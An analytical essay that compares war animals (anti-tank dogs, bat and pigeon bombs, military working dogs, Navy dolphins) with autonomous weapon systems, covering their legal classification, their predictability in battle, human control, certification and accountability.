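# War Animals as an Analogy for Autonomous Weapons

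## What is being compared, and how the law classifies it

War animals are animals that armies keep or train for use in armed conflict, including packhorses, messenger pigeons, explosive-detection dogs and attack dogs. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, ethicists and military officers have compared the two because both act by themselves once people send them out, may do things their senders did not expect, and cannot stand trial for what they do. Some of them think armies learned long ago how to work with such agents. Others think a machine is too unlike a dog for that experience to apply.

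Whether the comparison is sound depends mostly on how predictable a trained animal is, how well its handler (the person who trains, deploys and supervises it) can control it, and who is responsible when the wrong people are hurt. But "war animal" and "autonomous weapon" each cover a wide range of things, and their legal categories do not match neatly, so this section starts with those categories.

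### Autonomous weapon systems

The US Department of Defense set out this definition in Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and its key words are "select and engage". Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, uses them to sort weapons into four grades. An inert weapon, such as a stone or a rifle, needs a person operating it at the moment it does harm. An automated weapon, such as a simple landmine, can go off long after the people who laid it have left, but it responds to a fixed trigger and does not select targets. A semi-autonomous system does part of the selecting or engaging, but a person must take some step to complete the process. Crootof put most of the drones and "fire and forget" missiles of 2018 in this grade. An autonomous system can both select and engage targets by itself.

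Such systems already exist. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area, finds enemy radar emitters and destroys them. The US Navy's Aegis system, working with the Phalanx gun, has a mode for when the crew is incapacitated, in which it identifies and engages incoming missiles and aircraft on its own. More than thirty states had air and missile defenses with human-supervised autonomous modes when Crootof wrote.

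The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were in dispute in 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them rather than overhauling them. By December the department was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to work on rules until 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them.

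### The rules of war that bear on both

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. Its central rule for attacks is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is what they believe it to be.

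These duties fall on people. Combatants are members of a warring party's armed forces. They may lawfully fight and must obey the law of armed conflict. States must teach them that law and prosecute them for grave breaches of it. A war crime requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind, which courts usually take to mean intent or recklessness.

A weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can direct it at a military objective or control its effects. Treaties also ban specific weapons, such as permanently blinding lasers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct a weapons review, a legal check of each new weapon, means or method of warfare, to catch unlawful weapons before troops receive them. Crootof holds that customary law puts the same duty on every state, but Alcala (2026), in *Military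 Animals in Armed Conflict*, considers that open to debate. The disagreement matters for the United States, which has never ratified the Protocol but publicly describes its own review procedures.

### What armies delegate to animals

Most military animals have never had a role in choosing targets. Horses, mules, donkeys and camels carry people and supplies. Russian forces in Ukraine have reportedly gone back to using horses and donkeys to bring troops and supplies to the front. Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, explains that vehicles are scarce, that drones searching for targets near the front notice an animal less easily than a truck, and that an animal can carry more than a delivery drone. The army relies on the animal's strength and sure footing, but a person rides or leads it and decides where it goes, so the comparable machine is the vehicle it replaces.

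A messenger pigeon has more latitude because it finds its own route after release. But it flies only to its home loft, so the people who placed the loft chose the destination. An unarmed drone flying to preset coordinates is about as autonomous.

Detection is closer to the matter. Dogs search for explosives, and dolphins and sea lions for naval mines. The animal sorts the things it meets into those that belong to a class and those that do not, and people act on its answer. In Crootof's scheme this resembles a semi-autonomous system, since the animal does part of the selecting and a human being does the rest. (The canary that armies once used to detect poison gas hardly belongs in this company. It was nearer to a gauge.)

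The remaining use is attack, and even here only some animals resemble autonomous weapons. Alcala cites Pliny the Elder's *Natural History* as evidence that dogs fought in the front rank of ancient battles. A dog released at an enemy line chooses a man and attacks him, so it selects and engages a target in the full sense. In the Chremonidean War of the third century BC, the Megarians smeared pigs with pitch, set them alight and sent them against Macedonian war elephants. The pigs were unguided incendiaries. A war elephant directed by a driver on its neck is more like a tank. The Soviet anti-tank dogs and the American bat bombs of the Second World War fall somewhere between the burning pigs and the dog released at an enemy line.

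The long history of war animals provides much less direct evidence about weapons that choose their targets than its thousands of years suggest. Centuries of cavalry are evidence about working with a creature that has a will of its own, but they provide little evidence about handing over the choice of whom to attack.

### Objects, property and sometimes weapons

Humanitarian law distinguishes persons from objects, and lawyers have traditionally classed military animals as objects, whatever job the animal does. Alcala describes three consequences. An enemy may attack a military animal as a military objective because of how its owners use it. An enemy may also seize it as war booty, and the treaties expressly list horses among the property that captors may take from prisoners of war. Animals that carry only the wounded are protected as medical transports, a category that, according to the Red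 Cross commentary, extends "from the oxdrawn cart to the supersonic jet". American rules add some protections without changing the classification. An armed forces instruction calls working dogs "Government property" but requires dignified treatment throughout their lives, and a statute requires the military to make its animals available for adoption when it no longer needs them.

Nowrot (2015) concludes in *Animals at War* that animals that take a direct part in hostilities have neither the rights nor the obligations of combatants. The paper begins with a British military dog that went missing during an operation in Afghanistan in December 2013. Two months later the Taliban showed the dog in a video, gave assurances about its treatment and hinted at a prisoner exchange, although the dog was not legally a prisoner. The treaties hardly mention animals, apart from a ban on booby-traps attached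 to animals or carcasses, a rule about prisoners' horses, and a rule protecting livestock as civilians' food. Armies give animals more recognition by custom. Britain awarded 49 Dickin Medals, its decoration for animals, in the Second World War, and some dogs unofficially hold a rank above their handler's so that the handler will treat them with deference.

Neither category, object or combatant, fits an animal well. Peters and de Hemptinne (2022), in *A Plea for “Animalizing” the International Law of Armed Conflict*, point out that the law of objects seems to have been written for inanimate things. But combatant status would hardly help animals, since an enemy may target members of the armed forces at any time, and animals do not know what they have joined. Prisoners are usually interned to keep them from fighting again, and that reason no longer applies once an animal is separated from its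 handler. Peters and de Hemptinne therefore prefer to read "objects" broadly, as a first step toward better protection. An autonomous weapon is inanimate property and fits the category of objects except in that it acts. The dog and the machine share a legal classification, but much of the discomfort about classifying the dog as an object comes from its capacity to suffer, a concern that does not apply to the machine.

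An object that an army uses as a weapon comes under weapons law, and Alcala sees no reason to exempt living ones. An attack animal would then have to meet the same legal tests as a missile, and a party to Additional Protocol I would have to review it before first use. No state has formally acknowledged that a military animal could be a weapon, and none has confirmed reviewing one. In a passage of *Animals as War Weapons* that Alcala quotes, Jenks (2022) argues that if states insist that animals are objects, they should have to account for the cases in which those objects are weapons, and review them.

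### Crootof's four analogies

Crootof's argument is more about method than about animals. It starts from a difference in how the law treats weapons and combatants, the two things people usually compare autonomous weapons to. A weapon is lawful or unlawful because of its design, regardless of how a particular soldier uses it. Combatants are judged by their conduct, which the law regulates through training beforehand and the threat of punishment afterwards.

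Whether an autonomous system satisfies the rule of distinction can depend on whether it is compared to a weapon or a combatant. A commander can use it in a discriminating way, for instance by releasing it only where there are no civilians, so it meets the standard for weapons. But the law expects a soldier to tell civilians from combatants unaided, and Crootof wrote in 2018 that autonomous systems could not yet do this, so the same machine fails the standard for combatants. Better machine perception may change that result, but someone would still have to decide which standard applies.

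Crootof finds that both sides of the debate over a ban treat the machine as a soldier or as a weapon, whichever suits their argument. Advocates of a ban treat it as a soldier when they say it will break the law and escape punishment, and as a weapon when they say states can prohibit it as they prohibited blinding lasers. Opponents of a ban treat it as a weapon when they say commanders can use it lawfully, and as a soldier when they praise it for never being tired or vengeful. Crootof admits having done the same in earlier work.

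Each picture also leaves legal questions open. If the system is a weapon, reviewers have to decide how much testing is enough for something whose behavior depends on its surroundings. That is fairly easy for a system meant for outer space but hard for a ground vehicle that might go anywhere. A system that learns in the field may also become quite different from the one the lawyers approved. Crootof mentions possible remedies (short deployments, regular re-evaluation and resets, a ban on field learning for targeting) and notes that all of them would probably need new rules. An accountability gap also arises when a weapon causes unlawful harm and nobody meets the conditions for criminal guilt. For example, if a system unexpectedly destroys a hospital and the person who deployed it was neither malicious nor reckless, the law treats the deaths as an accident.

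Classifying an autonomous system as a combatant replaces the problem of reviewing it as a weapon with the problem of training it in the law of war. Courses in the law of war assume that students have common sense and a moral upbringing, whereas a program has only its code and training data. The threat of prison doesn't deter a program either, so the classification doesn't close the accountability gap.

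Crootof then considers two less common analogies. One is child soldiers, who act independently and, when young, may be incapable of mens rea. But states ban the use of child soldiers to protect children from war, and machines don't need that protection. The ban also closes the accountability gap in a way that is not available for autonomous weapons, because a commander who uses child soldiers commits a war crime whatever the children go on to do.

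Of the analogies compared, animals fit autonomous weapons best. They are not quite weapons, because they act independently and sometimes unpredictably, and they are not quite combatants, because a dog cannot learn the law of armed conflict or have a guilty mind. Armies train animals extensively to temper their independence, and limit their use because they are unpredictable. States were similarly limiting their use of autonomous weapons when Crootof wrote. South Korea, for example, said it used its armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, only with a human operator and along the fairly static border with the North.

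Crootof does not think the animal analogy can supply law for autonomous weapons, because there is no international law of animal combatants to borrow. Under a principle from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, states may do what international law does not forbid. International law does not address animal combatants, which suggests that states may use them as they wish. Crootof also objects that comparing autonomous weapons to animals, soldiers or children exaggerates the weapons' independence. An operator can switch a weapon to a semi-autonomous mode, a programmer can rewrite its code and an enemy can hack it. It may not have a body, since malware or a network of sensors and drones can also select and engage targets. Crootof concludes that states need new, supplementary law.

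### Is there really nothing to borrow?

Alcala's account, which does not mention Crootof, explains that the ordinary law of weapons applies to animals that armies use as weapons. The lack of a law of animal combatants therefore does not mean that the law offers no guidance. In a footnote, the US Law of War Manual names bat bombs as a rare example of an inherently indiscriminate weapon. This application of weapons law to an animal is in some tension with the finding that no state has acknowledged animals as weapons. Regardless, the appeal to *Lotus* fails for attack animals because general prohibitions already cover them.

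But this reply helps the animal analogy less than it seems to, because treating the attack dog as a weapon brings back the two gaps Crootof found in the weapon analogy. It has no standard for testing something that acts independently and no rule for something that goes on learning after approval. Dogs act independently and keep learning, so if states had reviewed their attack dogs under Article 36, their lawyers would have had to decide how many settings to test a dog in and when a dog with new habits needs a fresh review. People who review learning weapons could now consult those decisions, but if any such reviews exist, no state has disclosed one. Crootof is therefore right that the animal analogy offers little to copy at the international level, though more for lack of practice than of rules. This argument about international law does not rule out learning from national regulations, such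 as the US Army's regulation on military working dogs, which Crootof cites without asking what could be learned from it.

Jenks and Nowrot also apply the comparison in the other direction, using the debate on autonomous weapons to help animals. Jenks offers three strategies for protecting weaponized animals. The first is to rely on existing international, regional and domestic law in civil wars, and the second is to confront states with their duty to conduct weapons reviews. The third is to press governments that want to ban or regulate lethal autonomous weapons to support comparable action on weaponized animals. This last strategy can appeal to consistency, because a government that objects to machines choosing whom to attack would have to justify letting its dogs do so. Jenks expects the three strategies together to provide at most a patchwork of protection.

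Nowrot makes a more ambitious case for animals. He expects new technology to soon force a decision on whether humanitarian law should cover actors other than humans, so its forums may consider that case sooner than those of other legal fields. He does not think animals' inability to understand a combatant's duties rules out giving them rights, since small children hold legal rights without being able to fulfill the matching obligations. This argument does not extend to machines such as the Harpy, which, unlike small children and dogs, have no interests for a right to protect.

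## How predictable a trained animal is in battle

Crootof compares autonomous weapons to animals partly because both sometimes do things nobody expected. But people can mean three things when they call a trained animal predictable. They may mean that it does its task nearly every time in training. They may mean that it still does the task in conditions its training didn't include, such as shellfire. Or they may mean that its handlers can foresee how it will go wrong and keep people out of the way. A dog that runs home whenever a gun fires is useless in an attack, but it is predictable in this third sense because its handlers can plan for it fairly easily.

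The Red Army's anti-tank dogs are a good test of all three, because records survive from both the proving ground and the front.

### The Soviet anti-tank dogs

In the earliest design, the dog had to carry a charge to the target, drop it and run back. Popular histories say that no dog mastered this, so the army switched to a charge that killed the dog. Bezuglov (2023), in *Unknown Weapon of the Red Army*, describes archive papers that make this doubtful. In 1934, at the Monino airfield near Moscow, aircraft dropped dogs by parachute in boxes that opened on landing, within 400 meters of parked planes, a railway line and a fuel store. The dogs reached their targets and dropped six-kilogram saddles of explosives within 35 to 40 seconds, while the airfield went about its normal work. When one German shepherd, Nelly, lost her pack too early, she picked it up in her teeth and carried it to the plane.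 The army may instead have switched because a moving tank would soon leave a dropped charge behind.

In the later design, the dog wore a pouch with an upright lever. When the dog dived under a tank, the lever pulled out a safety pin and the charge exploded beneath the hull, according to a Soviet engineer's report of July 1941 translated in Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014). *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) explains that trainers taught the dive by feeding the dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that a hungry dog would look for food there.

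Anti-tank dogs performed very well on the proving ground. In March 1935 the army set 26 dogs against tanks fitted with experimental defenses. Every dog released at a tank with a mesh screen reached it, whether the tank was moving or standing still. Dogs got through an electrified fence because they were running so fast that they had passed the wire by the time they felt the shock. When four dogs attacked two flamethrower tanks, three of them kept coming back, and one, Vesta, crawled under a tank after the flames had singed her. In further trials in 1939 and 1940, dogs with dummy pouches dived under a moving tank without fail.

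Some dogs plainly had practiced on moving tanks, which does not fit the usual explanation of what went wrong later, that the army had trained its dogs on parked, silent ones. But the dogs of 1941 may not have had the same preparation, which according to Bezuglov took five to six months. A German war correspondent whom Szewczyk quotes reported prisoners as saying that most dogs were badly trained, that very few would crawl under a moving tank and that many were afraid of gunfire. The article appeared in a Berlin newspaper under the Nazis, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Soviet officers made a similar complaint in 1943 when they reviewed the dogs' service with one army. They found that units had neglected training and that dogs had lost their habits. They wrote that a trained dog stayed fit for combat for only three or four weeks, and that handlers had to send it under a moving vehicle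 at least twice a week.

The most detailed account of an early failure is a report by a Captain Vinogradsky, dated 16 October 1941. Popular versions put the group at about 30 dogs. Most turned back as soon as they were released and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, which led to six accidents. Nine ran around the field, terrified by the artillery, and looked for shelter in craters and gullies. Explosions killed three of these, two disappeared, and gunfire killed the rest as they tried to return. German soldiers shot three more dogs and took them away. About four exploded near German tanks, but there is no proof that they destroyed any.

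Szewczyk could trace this report only to fragments that a Ukrainian historian, Yuri Veremeev, put on a website without an archive reference. The date is at least plausible, because two days earlier the headquarters of the Western Front had ordered dog companies to four places west and north of Moscow. Tank Archives' *Tank Dogs in Combat* (2014) prints that order. However, most of that ground had already fallen, and the companies probably never fought there.

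If the report is roughly right, the dogs were reliable in training but not in battle. This kind of failure was foreseeable, since a frightened dog will often run to the person it knows. It was so dangerous because a dog jumping into a trench could trip the lever and set off its charge among its own side.

German units also adapted, warning each other about the dogs within weeks and shooting every dog they saw. Late in 1941 one regiment's radio operator counted 42 dead dogs in the snow, and the regiment's commander had heard of no successful attack in that sector. The Soviet trials had included flames and electric fences, but they could not test how German infantry would behave once they knew about the dogs.

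### The story about diesel

Several authors, including Crootof, attribute the dogs' attacks on Soviet tanks to smell. They say the trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, so on the battlefield the dogs looked for the smell of diesel instead of approaching German tanks, which ran on gasoline.

The translator at Tank Archives rejects this. According to the 1941 report, the tank that a dog blew up in the trials was an MS-1, an obsolete gasoline model, and it would have been wasteful to train dogs with the new diesel T-34 and KV tanks. One tank in one trial is not enough to show what every trainer used, but the T-26 and BT tanks in the 1935 tests that Bezuglov describes also burned gasoline. Many of the Soviet tanks still in service in 1941 did too, so the smell of fuel would have been a poor guide to whose tank it was, whichever kind the dogs had trained on.

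Erhard Raus, a German general whose memoir Szewczyk quotes, passed on reports that Soviet anti-tank dogs fleeing German fire had taken cover under Soviet tanks, which blew up. The dogs had learned that the space under a tank was a good place to be. As far as the records show, nobody had taught them to tell one army's tanks from another's. By 1943, Soviet instructions prohibited using the dogs in any joint operation with friendly armor.

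The American psychologist B. F. Skinner tells a similar story about gulls in the First World War. British submarines are said to have released food in the English Channel to teach gulls to follow submarines, and the gulls followed British and German ones alike. This did little harm because the gulls, unlike the dogs, carried no explosives and only showed people on shore where a submarine was.

### How many tanks the dogs destroyed

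Soviet statistics credit the dogs with 304 tanks, at an average of 13 dogs per tank. Bezuglov repeats a figure of more than 300 without questioning it. Szewczyk compared such claims with award applications, unit records and German accounts, and concluded that they were too high. Clerks had counted armored personnel carriers and other vehicles as tanks. They had also credited the dogs with vehicles that the handlers destroyed by other means, since the dog units carried grenades, anti-tank rifles and bottles of flammable liquid. One private at Stalingrad, for example, stopped one tank with his dog and hit the next with a bundle of grenades. The official figures are also inconsistent. They list 192 vehicles for 1941 and 1942 and 48 for 1943, a total of 240, but only 230 for the whole period to May 1944.

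The battle of Kursk in 1943 is the best-recorded case on the Soviet side. A battalion there had 52 dogs in three platoons. According to its chronicle, the dogs knocked out 12 tanks and the anti-tank rifles three, while a general who served there later put the figures at 15 and six. The chronicle also states that nobody could inspect the wrecks because they lay on ground the Germans held, and German sources do not mention such losses. The platoon with the most dogs achieved nothing because its commanders had put it on a hill and the German tanks drove around it through the valleys.

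Szewczyk judges that the dogs had minimal effect on moving vehicles. This may be a little harsh, since several award applications describe hits on advancing tanks, but people writing such applications have a reason to exaggerate. The army's decisions are better evidence. It stopped using the dogs on a large scale by the end of 1942, and from October 1943 it broke up the anti-tank companies and retrained dogs and handlers to find mines.

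### Bats and pigeons

Two American projects of the same war show how much an animal's predictability depends on what people ask it to do. The bat bomb relied on bats' untrained habit of settling under eaves and in other hidden places. Aircraft were to release thousands of bats over a Japanese city, each carrying a small incendiary time bomb, so that thousands of fires would start at about the same time. Skinner recounts that the United States never used the scheme because officials feared that Japan would mistake it for germ warfare and retaliate.

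An animal can behave as its users expect and still be unable to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. The bats in the bat bomb could be relied on to look for dark places to roost, but nobody could predict which roof a particular bat would choose, or steer it toward an arms factory and away from a house. This is enough to explain the US Law of War Manual's view, noted by the Lieber Institute, that the bat bomb is inherently indiscriminate.

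The pigeon project took almost every choice away from the animal. Skinner's *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) describes a plan to put pigeons in the nose of a gliding bomb called the Pelican. A lens projected an image of the ground onto a translucent plate. A pigeon, in a jacket that let it move only its head and neck, had learned to peck at the image of the target for grain. If the image drifted off center, the pecks opened the air valves more on one side, and the pressure difference steered the bomb back on course. People chose the target beforehand, trained birds on photographs of it and aimed the bomb toward it.

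Skinner's team was unusually thorough in testing its pigeons under new conditions. They exposed the birds to heat, cold, vibration, acceleration, changes in air pressure and the noise of pistol shots. They also checked how the birds responded when a familiar figure appeared upside down, in another size or color, or against another background. At a meeting with leading scientists in Washington, someone took the lid off the box, which let light flood the screen and a row of strangers peer in. The pigeon had been in its harness for 35 hours, but it kept pecking at the target. It stopped at once when one scientist blocked the projector, and resumed within a fraction of a second when the image came back.

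The government dropped the project anyway, and no pigeon ever steered a bomb in combat, so the evidence comes only from simulators, and mostly from the man whose idea it was. Still, later Navy research found that a single pigeon occasionally lost its target but otherwise tracked surprisingly well, and birds left idle for six years struck the right image immediately. The main difference from the dogs was the setting, since a frightened pigeon had no battlefield to run across and could do little worse than stop pecking.

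### Hipple's argument

In *Autonomous Weapons*, a 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge, US naval officer Matthew Hipple argues that people who accept war dogs have no new reason to fear autonomous weapons. In his view, a war dog already meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Dogs have served in war since King Alyattes set them on his enemies around 600 BC, "from Marathon to Kursk", and people have gone on trusting them at home with their children. Machines that attack by themselves are not new either, he writes, citing an American radar-guided glide bomb of 1944. He adds that engineers decide how lethal a machine is, how its software makes decisions, what its fail-safes are and where it operates, whereas a dog acts on instinct and on training that is "difficult, imperfect, and unique to each animal". He argues that the remaining fears are about misuse, which is possible with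 any weapon.

The definition fits some dogs better than others. Handlers usually released an anti-tank dog when a tank was within about 100 meters, so a person had often picked the target. Hipple's count of 2,500 dogs in recent American programs also includes dogs that search for explosives. His historical premise is true, but it supports less than he wants, because armies accepted risky agents within limits and sometimes reconsidered. At Kursk, one of his own examples, the dogs fought under rules that kept them away from friendly tanks, and the army began to disband their companies a few months later.

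The argument depends mostly on the premise about control, which is strongest for machines with hand-written rules. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack any radar that transmits on certain frequencies knows what it is built to detect. Hipple has this kind of machine in mind when he compares mere autonomy to a landmine, which does only what its designers explicitly built it to do.

In machine learning, by contrast, engineers show a program many labeled examples and adjust its internal settings until its answers match the labels. They choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the rule the program uses. If every tank in the examples stood on snow, the program may learn to respond to snow. It would then pass any test that used similar pictures but could fail in summer. The diesel story about the dogs is probably false, but it illustrates this kind of error well.

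The premise is therefore only partly right. As Crootof points out, operators can limit even a learning-based weapon's independence more sharply than an animal's. A machine doesn't panic or get hungry, and testers can freeze its program and run the same case twice, which they can't do with a dog. Hipple is right in these respects, but he also says that engineers determine the decision-making software, which is true of a learned program only in a weak sense. Tests help only to the extent that testers anticipate the conditions of battle, and the Soviet trials show that even imaginative testers can fall far short.

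Some of the remaining fears are about what can go wrong without misuse. A handler could release a dog at the right moment and still see it turn back toward the trench.

### One fault in many machines

Factories can reproduce a working design instantly and on an industrial scale, which Hipple considers an advantage of machines, but they also reproduce the design's faults.

Suppose each of 1,000 dogs has a 5 percent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, independently of the others. About 50 will do so, and the number will rarely fall outside 35 to 65. Now suppose 1,000 machines run the same program, which mistakes buses for trucks in certain light that occurs on 5 percent of days. The average is again 50 errors per 1,000 machines, but on most days there are none, and on a bad day every machine that meets a bus makes the same mistake. A commander can plan for the dogs' errors because their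 number is fairly steady, but the machines' record may look perfect until the light changes.

Skinner's design guarded against individual lapses by putting three pigeons in each bomb and letting the majority steer. If each bird loses the target 10 percent of the time and the lapses are independent, at least two of the three will lose it at once only 2.8 percent of the time. With seven birds, the chance that a majority fails is about 0.3 percent. If a program also erred 10 percent of the time, a vote among three copies looking at the same image would leave the error rate at 10 percent, because all three would be wrong together. Designers could regain some of the benefit by using programs built separately and trained on different examples.

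Animals can share faults too. The Soviet dogs varied considerably, but they had all learned to go under tanks, and the ones that sheltered under Soviet tanks seem to have acted on that training. Skinner's three birds were not fully independent either. He worked out a way to punish a bird that disagreed with the other two, which made it switch to their target, so two birds that chose the wrong ship could lead the third to choose it too.

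Copying also makes repairs easier. Once engineers have found a fault, they can correct it in every machine, whereas trainers have to retrain dogs one at a time. The harm a fault does before it is corrected depends on the system's "damage potential", a term that Paul Scharre, an analyst whom Crootof quotes, uses for the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could step in. An anti-tank dog could do only as much damage as the one explosive charge it carried, but the damage from a fault shared across a fleet depends on how many machines are running and how quickly somebody notices.

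## Human control when the animal works on its own

A handler can control a dog while it acts, with a leash or a shouted command. People can also control it beforehand, by training and testing it and by limiting what it does, where and when. Once an animal is out of sight and hearing, people have only the control they set up beforehand. The same is true of a weapon that has lost its radio link or acts too fast for anyone to step in.

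"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for the level of control people ought to keep over a weapon's use of force. The standard is contested, and much of the dispute is about whether control exercised beforehand can ever be enough.

### A dog within call

American rules for dogs that bite rely heavily on human control when the dog acts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2011) defines a team as one trained dog and one trained handler, and normally forbids sending the dog out without the handler. The Air Force manages the dog program for all the services, and its instruction, *Military Working Dog Program* (2022), sets out when a handler may release a dog.

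Before releasing the dog, the handler must make sure that it has identified the right person. If there is time, the handler shouts "Halt or I will release my dog", also in the local language when abroad, and tells bystanders to stand still. The handler then follows the dog as closely as possible and calls it off if the person stops, surrenders or disappears from view. Handlers may not release a dog at somebody in a crowd, or at somebody they cannot see, except to search an unoccupied building. If children are present, handlers may release a dog only as a last resort short of deadly force. In one test, the handler sends the dog to bite a person and then calls it off. The dog must not bite, whatever the person does.

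The U.S. Army has taken a similar approach. An older edition of *Army Regulation 190-12* treated releasing a dog as the minimum force necessary when the alternatives were letting someone suspected of a serious offense escape or using deadly force. An Army rule in the Code of Federal Regulations listed dogs just below deadly force and required a challenge or an order to halt before a dog attacked. The 2019 edition of *Army Regulation 190-12* was still current in August 2025, when *Canine Holistic Health and Fitness* (2025) cited it.

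Even a dog this close to its handler makes some decisions alone. Handlers must warn people that the dog may bite without a command. When a handler escorts a suspect, the dog may attack if the suspect moves suddenly, and trainers rehearse this so that the dog will do it without a command. The Air Force has therefore delegated to the dog a small decision to use force. But the decision concerns one person, whom a human has already chosen and who is walking a few feet from a leashed dog. The Air Force also classes the bite as less-lethal force, and its instruction is mostly about guarding and policing bases, not attacking an enemy.

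### Dolphins and sea lions

Heather Roff, a researcher who has testified to governments about autonomous weapons, thinks the US Navy's marine mammals are a better model. In *Analogies in War* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, she argues that they exemplify meaningful human control.

The Navy has trained marine mammals since 1959 and now relies on bottlenose dolphins and California sea lions. According to *Marine Mammal Program*, a page by NIWC Pacific, the Navy center that runs the program, dolphins easily find mines that are hard to detect with electronic sonar in shallow water and cluttered harbors. The dolphin drops a marker buoy near the mine and human divers then take over, according to the Naval Undersea Museum's *Marine Mammals Missions*. Sea lions recover equipment, and FAS's *Marine Mammal Systems (MMS)* describes them attaching a grabber to training mines as deep as 1,000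 feet.

The marine mammals work without a leash and swim freely out to sea and back, according to the Department of War's *Marine Mammal Program Contributes to National Security*. Roff stresses that they work out of their trainers' sight and adapt to changing conditions without direction, which is what supporters of autonomous weapons want from machines. In Roff's view, people keep control because animal and trainer form a team. The trainer makes sure the animal is trained and certified and decides on each deployment, while various authorities train, certify and supervise the trainer.

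The Navy's use of dolphins and sea lions to find mines is good evidence that an armed service can rely on an agent it cannot watch. During the invasion of Iraq, the animals tagged mines in the Persian Gulf for divers to disable, and a mine they missed could have sunk a ship. But their work is almost entirely finding things, so a dolphin that marks a harmless object only sends a diver on a wasted trip. Trainers have taught dolphins to disable mines, but the animals had never done so with live explosives when the program's director spoke to Navy Times for *Sea lions, dolphins still fleet's underwater guardians* (2015).

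Guarding harbors comes closest to using force against people. The Navy sent dolphins to detect and mark intruding swimmers in Vietnam in 1970 and 1971 and in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The animal can tag swimmers before they notice it, but security staff capture them. The Navy denies the old rumors of attack dolphins and attributes them to decades of secrecy about the program.

Roff says that the Navy's animals are not weapons, and identifies the hardest problem for the comparison. A commander weighs the likely civilian harm before deploying an autonomous weapon, but the weapon later decides whether to fire at a particular target, and that decision can override the commander's or make it moot. A dolphin never makes this kind of decision. The Navy's animals work far from people without using force, and the Air Force's dogs use force with a handler running behind them. Autonomous weapons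 would combine that distance with the use of force. The Soviet anti-tank dogs came closer to this, but they are a poor model to follow.

### What a certificate is worth

Roff supports the argument about certification with a police dog case, *Florida v. Harris* (2013). The US Supreme Court had to decide when a drug dog's alert gives an officer probable cause, a good enough reason in law to search a vehicle. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, sheriff's officer William Wheetley led his German shepherd, Aldo, around Clayton Harris's truck during a traffic stop in 2006, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo had been trained to detect, but he found ingredients for methamphetamine. At a second stop, Aldo alerted at the same door and Wheetley found nothing of interest.

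Florida's highest court held that police always needed records of how a dog had performed in the field, including its false alerts, and Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can leave out a dog's mistakes and can make correct alerts look false. If a dog misses hidden drugs, the officer doesn't search and nobody learns of the mistake. If it alerts and the officer finds nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. Controlled tests avoid these problems because the examiners know where the drugs are. Courts may therefore presume that an alert is reliable if a genuine organization has certified the dog after such a test, or if the dog has recently passed a training program. Defendants can still object that the test was too lax, that the handler cued the dog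 or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

Roff concludes that reliability depends on continued training, and a dog cannot train without its handler. A weapon that learns would likewise need continual training in a real-world environment, and could not sit in a warehouse as ordinary munitions do. Roff's conclusion goes somewhat beyond the ruling, under which a certificate can be enough and controlled tests count for more than field experience. But the facts of the case support Roff. Aldo's certificate had expired, and the state won partly because dog and officer had taken a 40-hour refresher course and trained for four hours every week.

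The ruling is harder to apply to weapons because probable cause requires only a "fair probability" that a search will turn something up. The opinion notes that a detection dog "recognizes an odor, not a drug", and that this usually doesn't matter, since an odor is reason enough to search. A targeting program similarly recognizes a pattern in images or radio signals that usually belongs to a military target. Wheetley could open the truck to check whether the dog was right, but a weapon that fires on the pattern does so before anyone has checked the target.

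A certificate's reliability also depends on the test behind it. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* warns that the training and testing of drug dogs are not standardized, so programs may vary greatly.

The Air Force requires an explosives dog to score at least 95 percent on a validation test, which its kennel runs at least every 180 days. The test includes two or more trials for each odor and one search where nothing is hidden. For a dog trained on all nine explosives on the Air Force's list, two trials per odor means 18 hidden samples. If the score is the share of samples found, the dog must find all 18, because one miss lowers its score to 94.4 percent. A dog that finds 90 percent of samples on average has only about a 15 percent chance of passing, while one that misses one sample in 1,000 has about a 98 percent chance.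 The test therefore screens out poor dogs but provides almost no information about rare failures.

Machines are easier to test in large numbers of trials. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A dog tested on 18 samples twice a year would take more than 80 years to complete them. A computer can run that many simulated cases quickly, although the results are only reliable to the extent that the simulation resembles battle.

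### Applying the kennel's rules to machines

Chen's (2023) master's thesis at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, *Non-human Combatants under International Humanitarian Law*, proposes learning from these national rules and includes a Chinese translation of Army Regulation 190-12. Chen accepts that dogs and autonomous weapons are both unpredictable, but argues that several countries already supervise their dog teams closely enough to make the dogs' behavior after release reasonably predictable. Chen wants similar supervision for teams of people and machines, partly so that operators do not become scapegoats for systems they did not design or program.

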